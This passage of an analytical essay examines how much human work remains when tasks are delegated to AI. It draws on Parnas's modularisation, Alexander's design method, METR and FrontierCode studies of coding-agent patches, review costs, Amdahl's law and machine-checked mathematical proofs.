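| Alphabetize gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetizing and output modules | Alphabetizing module |

The information-hiding division also lets teams start work sooner, because they mainly need to agree on the names of the requests and what each one returns. The step-by-step division requires them to agree first on detailed memory formats, which Parnas considered a major part of the work.

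Parnas wrote that "both schemes will work." A tester could confirm that each module in either division does its job, for instance that the shifting module produces three versions of a three-word title. Those tests can't show which division is better, because each one compares a module with a specification that comes from the division. Testing the finished program might not help either, because, as Parnas pointed out, the two divisions could produce identical programs once assembled.

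Counting the modules that each change affects does distinguish the two divisions. A program could probably do the counting, but somebody has to supply the list of changes by forecasting what users will want. If only the input format changes, the two divisions do equally well. If nobody changes the program, the step-by-step division may be preferable because, as Parnas warned, constant requests between modules can slow a program down unless the programmers take special care.

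Parnas reports that small experiments suggest most programmers would propose roughly the step-by-step division. Agreement among competent people is therefore weak evidence that a split is good. Parnas later found a mistake in his own division. He had specified the order in which the shifting module lists its lines, although the other modules didn't need to know it. This ruled out a version that lists the lines alphabetically, which would have left the alphabetizing module with nothing to do.

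A good division can be reused. Parnas had used the same approach for a translator for a simple programming language. The division worked both for a version that translated a whole program in advance and for several that ran it as they read it, and many of the parts needed only slight changes.

### Letting a computer draw the boundaries

The architect Christopher Alexander, who had trained as a mathematician, tried to find the right division by calculation. His *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) sets out a method that works roughly as follows:

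1. List everything that could go wrong with the design, in as much detail as possible. Steadman, in *Christopher Alexander and 'Notes on the Synthesis of Form'*, gives Alexander's example of a kettle, which must pour cleanly and must not be hard to pick up when hot. Alexander listed twenty more requirements for it.
2. For each pair of requirements, decide whether meeting one could affect the other.
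3. Have a computer divide the list into groups with as few links between them as possible, and then divide each group in the same way.
4. Find a form that satisfies each small group, and combine these forms into larger ones until the design is complete.

Alexander used a set of lights to explain why this should help. A lit light stands for an unsolved problem, and each second it has a 50 percent chance of going out. A dark light has a 50 percent chance of coming back on if it is connected to a lit one, just as solving one design problem can reopen another. If ten lights are all connected, they take an average of 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to all go dark. Two separate groups of five take about 48 seconds, and ten unconnected lights take about 5.

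Alexander's main example was the reorganisation of an Indian farming village of 600 people. In *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander* (2023), Richard Gabriel describes his own attempt to reproduce the result. Alexander had listed 141 requirements and found about 1,400 interactions among their 9,870 possible pairs. His analysis produced four main groups and twelve smaller ones. One of the twelve combined the sacredness of cattle, cattle disease, the sale of milk and the prevention of famine, and Alexander proposed a shared centre for them. He warned designers not to label the groups with familiar terms such as "acoustics", because the purpose was to escape the categories they already had. Parnas's step-by-step division suggests his worry was reasonable.

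Gabriel doubts that the computer did all the work. Alexander argued for a central milking place partly because farmers who milked their cows at home would water down or otherwise adulterate the milk. None of the 141 requirements mentions this. Alexander had lived in a village in India, and he seems to have used some of what he knew about it in the design without listing it as a requirement.

The calculation also left a lot undecided. Gabriel rebuilt one of Alexander's programs and ran it 100 times on one main group, the 40 requirements about communal life. The program starts from random divisions, so its results can vary, and the 100 runs produced 70 different divisions. All 70 scored the same on their first cut, and better than Alexander's published division. Their scores differed at the finest level, where two tied for the best. The score depends only on the links between requirements,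 so it can't show which division would lead to a better village.

Alexander himself soon listed three weaknesses of this program. Repeatedly dividing a list in two can miss how the whole fits together. The scoring formula relied on assumptions that few real systems satisfy. The most natural groups often overlap, but the program put every requirement in exactly one group.

*A City is Not a Tree* (1965), Alexander's next major essay, was about overlap. He argued that planners divide cities into separate districts and functions because people find such divisions easy to picture. He asked readers to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball. These can be grouped as fruits and balls or as small and large objects, but he thought nobody could picture both groupings at once. His example of a useful overlap is the taxi. Taxis need fast traffic to find passengers, and pedestrians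 must be able to hail them anywhere, so taxis can't work under a plan that completely separates cars from pedestrians.

Alexander proposed the semilattice, a mathematical structure that allows overlap, but admitted that he could not yet show a plan for such a city. He wrote that "the overlap must be the right overlap", since a rubbish bin is full of overlap too. Harary and Rockey (1976) rejected his mathematical conclusion in *A city is not a semilattice either*, but still saw value in analysing cities this way.

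Steadman's more basic objection is that nobody can write the full list of requirements before choosing a form. A spring-driven clock needs an escapement, the mechanism that releases the spring's energy in steady ticks, but an electric clock doesn't. So the detailed requirements for a clock depend on a choice that the method postpones until after the analysis. A transit plan has the same problem, because a tunnel needs emergency exits and a bus lane doesn't.

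New requirements also appear during the work. The Making of Making Sense, a newsletter, notes that Alexander's program relied on having a complete list of requirements at the start, since computing was so scarce that a project could probably run it only once. A designer can now rerun such a program whenever a new requirement appears. The newsletter adds that rerunning it would require a very different approach to contracts and project management, presumably because dividing the project differently can change who is responsible for what.

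By 1971 Alexander had given up on the method. Oddly Influenced's *Addendum to "What got left out of software patterns"* (2022) reprints the preface he wrote that year for a new edition of his book. In it he calls the formal procedure unnecessary and rejects the study of design methods as a subject separate from design. But he kept the idea of near-decomposability, and still wanted designers to look for small sets of requirements that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. He now thought they could find these sets without a calculation, by drawing on their experience of buildings and thinking about the conflicts in them.

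### Artists who took their time

If framing takes experience and judgment, people who put more effort into it might do better work. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tested a version of this idea in the 1960s at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, 31 students came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some of them, arranged them on an empty table and had an hour to draw them.

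About half the students quickly chose their objects and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, changed materials, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. The researchers called this problem finding. Their measures included how many objects a student handled, how closely the student explored them and how unusual the final choice was. Art critics judged the problem finders' drawings more original and more aesthetically compelling.

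Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, sales and other signs of a career in art. The problem finders had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether.

The study was small, and it doesn't show that problem finding caused the success. Students who cared more about art may have explored more in the studio and persisted longer afterwards. The critics and galleries may also have shared a taste for originality, which would mean the drawings and careers aren't independent evidence. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi noted that problem finding was not enough for success, and that artists also had to earn a living and win recognition. They thought problem finding mattered most in fine art, since commercial artists usually work on problems that a client has set.

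How the students worked may matter more for the framing premise than what became of them. Those who explored most changed their minds about what they were drawing after they had begun to draw, rather than settling the problem first and then solving it. If other creative work is like this, a person who supplies a framing at the start and comes back to inspect the result will miss the decisions made in between.

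### Propose many, choose one

Someone who hopes to split up such tasks can accept all this and reply that people don't have to find the right division themselves. An AI system could propose 50 ways to divide a task, with reasons for each, and a person would only have to recognise a good one.

Parnas's article is some evidence for this reply. Most programmers would have proposed the step-by-step division, but a reader who sees both divisions beside the five changes can tell within minutes which is easier to modify, because they can check each division against the list. Comparing several proposals can also reveal what one has left out. If one transit plan counts journeys to hospitals and another doesn't, an official who would never have thought of hospitals will probably notice the difference.

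This applies the asymmetry premise to framings instead of finished parts, and it can fail for the same reasons. A reader can confirm that a division still works under five listed changes, but can't rule out that some other change will matter. Comparing 50 proposals won't help if they all leave out the hospitals.

The benefit of more proposals is also limited, because they raise the chance of including a good one but not the chance that an accepted one is good. Suppose one proposed framing in ten is good, and a judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The chance that at least one is good is 65 percent with 10 proposals and more than 99 percent with 50. But out of every 100 proposals, the judge accepts 9 good ones and 18 bad ones, so a framing picked at random from those accepted is bad two times in three, however many the system proposes. If the judge accepted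 only 2 percent of the bad ones, the pick would be good 83 percent of the time. A judge who can rank proposals may gain more from seeing many of them, but only if the ranking is reliable among those that look best.

An AI system can also help by asking questions. A customer who orders an index program probably won't mention whether the list of titles might one day outgrow the computer's memory. A system that guesses may deliver a program that passes every test but is hard to change a year later. If the system asks, the customer can answer in a minute, even without knowing why the answer affects the design. Such questions could be valuable because people leave a lot unsaid, as those who wrote rubrics for research reports found. But they help only if the system picks the questions that matter and the customer knows the answers.

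Choosing between framings may also lead to a regress, because the choice requires a standard and the standard is itself part of a framing. Parnas's readers prefer information hiding if they care about ease of change, but someone who cares only about speed might not. An AI system could also propose several standards, but then somebody would have to choose among those.

In practice the regress stops when somebody makes a judgment without further criteria, as Alexander came to think designers should. That one decision may replace thousands, so the human's share of the task can still be small, but all the work based on the decision depends on it being right.

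People can also test a framing by using it. A software team can divide a program into modules, make the first few changes that customers request and count how many modules each change affects. This takes time, but the team can still reorganise the program if the division works badly. A city can't easily move a tunnel, but it can run buses along a proposed tram route for a year before laying track. That would show how many people want to make the journey, though not how many would move house to live beside a tram.

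## How much human work is left when the checks pass?

The residue premise is that little human work remains if the framing is right and every part of a task passes its check, and that people do this work reliably. The claim about size is easiest to test in software, because programmers routinely write tests and somebody still has to decide whether each change is good enough to use.

On large open-source projects, that person is a maintainer. A contributor submits code changes (a patch) to address a reported problem or feature request (an issue), and a maintainer either merges the patch into the project or asks for more work. A program can run the tests, but the maintainer has to judge whether the patch should be merged. Comparing the patches that pass the tests with those that maintainers would merge gives a first estimate of the residue.

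### Good enough to pass, good enough to merge

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this comparison in its August 2025 *Research Update*, using 18 issues from two large software projects. Maintainers had resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. It came with 26 tests. METR gave the issues to an agent, a language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that can edit files and run commands on its own. It then ran the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not seen.

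The agent passed all the tests for an issue 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, each for a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence of what tests miss.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
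| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Four patches are too few to show how often a passing patch is ready. Even if half of all passing patches were ready, four picked at random would all fall short one time in sixteen. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the whole task took. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough because its own researchers made them by comparing the agent's patches with the maintainers'. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted more of the patches.

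In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding-agent benchmark that scores patches automatically. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a machine had written a patch.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their project's past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR counted 68 percent acceptance as a score of 100, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50. With this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the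 tests would not have been merged.

Some rejected patches ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the issue even though they had passed the tests for it. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patches were accepted more often still, mostly because their code quality was better.

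METR does not conclude that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which may have led them to accept more patches, since missing tests were a problem in all four passing patches of the earlier study.

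### Leftovers that can become checks

Some of the work in METR's table doesn't need human judgment. An agent can run an existing program to find formatting faults before it submits a patch. A person who notices missing documentation can ask the agent to write it. Much of the 26 minutes may therefore be work that a machine could do once a person had pointed it out.

*Introducing FrontierCode* describes an attempt to write down everything a maintainer would point out about a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in the subject. For 150 tasks, they asked more than 20 maintainers what a patch would need before they would merge it. Many of the resulting criteria can be checked without anyone's judgment.

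| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Run tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks, and the formatting is right | Run a command and see whether it reports an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Run them on the original program, where they must fail |
| The patch touches only what it needs to | Count files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's judgment as well |
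| The code is readable and follows the project's habits | Ask a language model, using written instructions |

The check on the agent's own tests shows how a judgment can become a procedure. A test for a repair is useless if the program passed it before the repair, so rejecting such a test doesn't take an expert. This rule doesn't catch every bad test, but it catches a common kind with almost no effort.

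Lu and colleagues call an essential criterion a blocker, and a patch that fails one scores zero. Any other patch earns a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. That works out to roughly 87 percent on the easiest 50. The amount of human work left therefore varies widely between tasks, even within one benchmark.

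Scoring failed tasks as zero also makes the remaining work look larger than it is. If a task has ten blockers and an agent meets each with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, it passes 35 percent of the time, but a typical failure needs only one or two repairs. Raising the probability for each blocker to 99 percent would lift the pass rate to 90 percent. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, covers a revised version of the benchmark. Models newer than Opus 4.8 have come out since June.

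One task shows what is hard to specify in advance. A maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function, which adds the word "warning" and sends the message to the error channel. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and the rest straight to the error channel. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

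A simple script could now look for that mistake, but somebody first had to foresee that the function might change, the same kind of forecast Parnas needed to choose between his two ways of dividing a program. Writing such criteria was also slow. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, and the whole set took over 6,000. Part of that time went into testing the criteria. Authors tried to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete patch, then wrote a valid but unusual patch to see whether the criteria rejected it.

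As with other rubrics, so much effort is worthwhile only if the result is reused, for example in rules that apply to every patch in a project. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, has measured how well models follow one such rule. Its maintainers want contributors to use the toolkit's own functions, because a hand-written replacement may pass the checks but "isn't the Rails way". Claude Fable 5.1 came up with the right function unprompted in 26 of 63 runs (41 percent), and no earlier model had exceeded 35 percent. Developers can train models on a rule once compliance is scored, so this part of the remaining human work will probably shrink. But there is little reason to write a rule for a decision that arises only once, such as how one particular warning function might change.

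### The time it takes to look

Delegation also creates new human work, because somebody has to read what the machine produced. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data. The project had about 300 patches waiting in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. His *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that submitted 12 patches in under three hours. At half an hour each, a maintainer would need six hours to review them.

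Better tests would not remove this burden. Lamb finds that much AI-written code is technically correct but misdirected. Some patches address the wrong problem or one that no user has, and others treat a symptom instead of the cause. A patch for a problem nobody has can pass every test its author thinks of. The fault is in how the problem was framed, so a maintainer has to decide whether the change should be made at all before checking whether it works.

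Some of that reading time depends on what arrives with the patch. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. They cared whether a patch had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and evidence beyond the routine automatic tests, and whether its contributor would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. They did not reject patches merely because an AI system had written them. Roy calls the extra work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". An agent can supply the limited scope, the reason and the evidence, at least in form. Responsibility is harder to delegate, because the project needs somebody it can still reach if the code fails a year later. The survey did not measure reviewers' hours, only what they said they would do.

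Combining patches takes time too. A team in Google Cloud's technology office found that its bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. One engineer had built a feature so large that no single reviewer could understand it. When the team tried to split the work into smaller patches, the first could not be merged without the second, or the second without the third. Nobody had divided the work with separate review in mind.

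### A ceiling on the speed-up

Even a small human share sets a limit on how much time delegation can save. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that stays human, and suppose machines do the rest *k* times as fast. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

This never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors helps little if part of a program has to run in sequence.

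| Share that stays human | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines are fast enough, reducing the share of work left to people saves far more time than speeding up the machines further. If people must do a third of a 40-hour project, it still needs more than 13 hours of their time, so replacing a fast machine with one ten times faster saves almost nothing. Reducing the human share to a tenth lowers that time to four hours, and reducing it to a hundredth lowers it to 24 minutes.

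METR's repair estimate, which corresponds to the first row, does not include the time needed to instruct the agent or read its patch. If those took another 26 minutes, the human share would be two-thirds and the limit only 1.5. If they took 52 minutes, delegation would save nothing. This extra time helps to explain a result from early 2025 that surprised METR. Experienced developers in a randomised trial took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, although agents of that period could already resolve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents* quotes METR as saying in early 2026 that AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

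Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system, applied the same arithmetic to programming in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He separated the accidental difficulties of software, which come from tools such as a clumsy programming language or a slow machine, from the essential difficulty of working out what the software should do and how its parts should fit together. He thought deciding what to build was the hardest part. Removing all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive, he wrote, only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He doubted that its share was still so large, and predicted that no single advance would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

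Brooks's division between accidental and essential work resembles the one between checkable work and the work left to people, but he was writing about tools that help people express a design. Coding agents also produce designs, and they write tests, which Brooks counted partly as essential work. His arithmetic still holds, but *s* is now whatever work machines cannot be trusted with, and that no longer includes some essential work. Formatting and documentation are accidental by his standard, yet they were among the most common faults in METR's passing patches. The work left to people is therefore not the same as the hard work, and it depends partly on what developers have so far bothered to train agents to do.

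Part of what Brooks called the essence of software development looks more durable. He argued that clients usually don't know exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it, so he recommended building prototypes early. Agents make prototypes much cheaper to build, but the client still has to try each one. It can still take an afternoon of use to find out that a booking system annoys the front-desk staff, however quickly an agent built it.

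### What counts as the human share

The limit of 1/*s* is only as informative as the estimate of *s*, and companies often publish figures for something else. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and then to 75 percent. This doesn't mean that people do only a quarter of the work, because they also request and review the generated code.

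Google DeepMind counts code changes instead of lines. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88 percent of the laboratory's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. That figure is consistent with either a little or a lot of remaining human work, because it doesn't measure how long people spend on each change. Suppose a typical change once took two hours of human work. If the 88 percent now need five minutes each and the rest need none, people still do under 4 percent of the original work, which limits the speed-up to about 27 times. If they need an hour each, the share is 44 percent and the speed-up is limited to about 2.3 times.

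The laboratory's overall progress suggests that the remaining human work, or something else outside coding, still matters a great deal. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, reports that AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remain involved even where machines have taken over components. Under the formula, this is compatible with AI writing large amounts of code. If coding were a fifth of the work of building a model and became instantaneous, building the model would go only 1.25 times as fast.

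Evidence from Anthropic is more favourable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), summarising the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and that AI assistance may account for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where the least human work should remain.

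A more direct measure is how much human time it takes to reach a fixed result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training language models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Everyone used AI, so the pilot does not show how long an unaided person would have taken. The score was the program's running time, so participants also did not have to judge for themselves whether their work was good.

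Epoch AI holds human time fixed and measures how much work gets done. It looked at the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. It added up the estimates for each contributor on each day. On a small but growing fraction of those days, the contributor's changes were estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. For someone who worked eight hours, that is a speed-up of at least three, so the human share on such a day was at most a third. This method accounts for time spent on reviewing and failed attempts, because they use up the contributor's day. But it relies on AI estimates of the hours, and it counts work on unnecessary features as much as work on necessary ones.

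### Small in hours, large in value

All these measures count hours or output. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study a different kind of limit in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. In that model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so if one task goes badly enough, excellent work on the others is worth little. Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks.

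Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker has 12 hours. The quality of each task is the number of hours she spends on it divided by 12, and the value of the job is the product of the three qualities. If she spends four hours on each task, the value is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. If a machine takes over one task and does it only as well as she did, she has six hours for each of the others, and the value more than doubles, to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. If the machine takes a second task at the same quality, the value rises to 1/9. If it takes the third as well, the value falls back to 1/27, because she could have spent all 12 hours on that task and done it at quality 1, while the machine does it at 1/3.

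She worked 12 hours at every stage before the last, so counting hours would have shown no saving until then. A large human share of the work can therefore mean that people are spending their time where it adds most, and a small share can mean that they handed over too much. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because better or cheaper work on the automated tasks makes the remaining tasks more valuable. On their account, forecasts that only count the tasks a machine could do in a job will overstate how many workers it replaces.

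Software fits this model only in part. Thin documentation makes a patch less useful but not worthless, so FrontierCode adds up the scores for lesser criteria and gives zero only when a patch fails a blocker. Solving the wrong problem fits the model better because it makes the whole patch worthless. A maintainer might notice in two minutes that a patch treats a symptom rather than the cause. If that were the only human work left in a two-hour task, it would take less than 2 percent of the original time, and the formula would allow a sixtyfold speed-up. But if nobody notices the mistake, the rest of the work is wasted.

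Noticing a problem takes skill as well as time. Almost any contributor can put a patch into the right format in fifteen minutes, but only someone who knows the project well can see in two minutes that the patch fixes the wrong thing. If a company employs such a person, very little work remains. Otherwise, the last 2 percent may be as hard to supply as the whole task was, and those two minutes are harder to buy than more machine time.

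People usually gain this kind of knowledge by writing patches and having others criticise them. Lamb used to review every newcomer's patch carefully because submitting one took real effort, and he credits this with helping DataFusion build a strong community of contributors. He could not keep it up once submissions surged. From June to October 2026, the number of accounts submitting a first patch each month more than tripled. But he thinks most new patches came from short prompts with little human attention, so the project may not have gained many future reviewers.

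## When a proof has been machine-checked, what is left to explain?

Mathematics comes closer than software to satisfying all four premises. A program can check a proof, however hard the proof was to find. If every step is valid, the whole proof is valid, whereas software patches that work individually can still conflict. Mathematicians also tend to state open problems precisely, so a machine that solves one doesn't have to guess what they wanted. The work left for humans is then mostly explanation, which means helping people see why a result is true and what they can do with it.

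### What Lean certifies

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step and, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, makes each one basic enough for a computer to check mechanically. Many recent formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language built for the purpose. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

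The kernel checks a proof only against the theorem as someone has stated it in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*<sup>*n*</sup> + *y*<sup>*n*</sup> = *z*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A translator who forgets "positive" has written a false statement, and Lean would rightly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a disproof. Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions.

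Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem can be a small job. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library. A specialist can read nine lines carefully in a few minutes. But 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

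The results themselves were cheap. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per result was about 11 times that estimate.

Formalising a proof used to take experts years, but it is now much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But nobody is likely to learn much by reading the output, since the formal proof of Fermat's Last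 Theorem, for example, runs to some 13 million lines.

### Eight days in October

The mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. It concerns waves that focus, like ripples converging on a point. A wave can be extremely concentrated for an instant, but Sogge conjectured that at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than at its worst. His conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero area in the plane, but according to the Kakeya conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it.

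Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles Kakeya in every dimension. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), describes the key idea as a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The Lean version of the proof was ready the next day.

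OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, so most of the eight days came after the proof had passed its check. The company spent some of that time asking outside experts how to release the result, and they advised it to publish the AI-written proof directly. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked the experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the new results.

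The same announcement included a machine-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that no algorithm can solve a certain basic logic problem much faster than by brute force. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. OpenAI asked three specialists, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, to lead the work of checking and explaining the result. Other researchers can learn from the disproof that their assumption was false, but not how much faster each of their own problems can be solved. Finding practical algorithms will take a lot more work.

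By comparison, people explain proofs slowly. Wang and Zahl's proof came out in 2025, and Tao published a non-technical account of it, *Rotating needles in space*, in August 2026. In 16 pages and 11 figures, he explains what the Kakeya conjecture is, why it matters and how Wang and Zahl proved it in three dimensions. Nobody could write a comparable account of the local smoothing proof until somebody had understood it.

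### What mathematicians want from a proof

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Brumfiel (2026), of the American broadcaster NPR, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, had explained in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) why such understanding matters to mathematicians. He thought their job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was one way of doing it. When two mathematicians used a huge computer calculation in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many of their colleagues were unhappy. Thurston believed that few of them doubted the result, but that they wanted to understand why it was true.

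Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which fill a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". Thurston did not think the subject was exhausted. He had written his papers for readers who already shared his background, and few outsiders could learn to think as he did. For his next large project, on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and shared tools, and many people joined in.

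This is one man's account of one field, and fashions in mathematics also change for other reasons. But it shows how a series of correct proofs could leave fewer people working on a subject. Thurston could at least explain his thinking later.

In September 2026, twenty-five mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal made a related argument in a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies use the same problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, the answers arrive without that process. The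 medallists also say that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

Problems also teach the people who fail to solve them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and wrote down their differences, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that *n*th powers always lead to a constant in this way, and that the constant is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He made no progress on the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. A child could still learn this way from a solved problem, as Gowers did from the case of cubes, which Euler had settled two centuries earlier. Research students may find it harder to spend three years on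 a question that a machine could answer within days.

### The value of a bare answer

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) finds the medallists' gloom odd, noting that they published their declaration in what should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics. OpenAI's model had just solved one of the million-dollar prize problems. As Scientific American reported, the model proved that the standard equations of fluid motion sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. Physicists can use that fact without following the proof.

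Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that a machine-checked theorem nobody understands is one more tool. His reason is that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have never fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which was too long for any one of them to absorb. He also regards understanding as partly a luxury, since people live among many things they don't fully understand.

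The October release supports him. Its theorem about the zeta function removes an assumption from many earlier results, and four other papers in the release cite it. A mathematician needs only the statement of a theorem to use it this way, but needs the ideas in the proof to prove a similar theorem or find out why the method stops where it does. Nguyen and the medallists disagree mainly about how much of the value of mathematics lies in this second kind of use.

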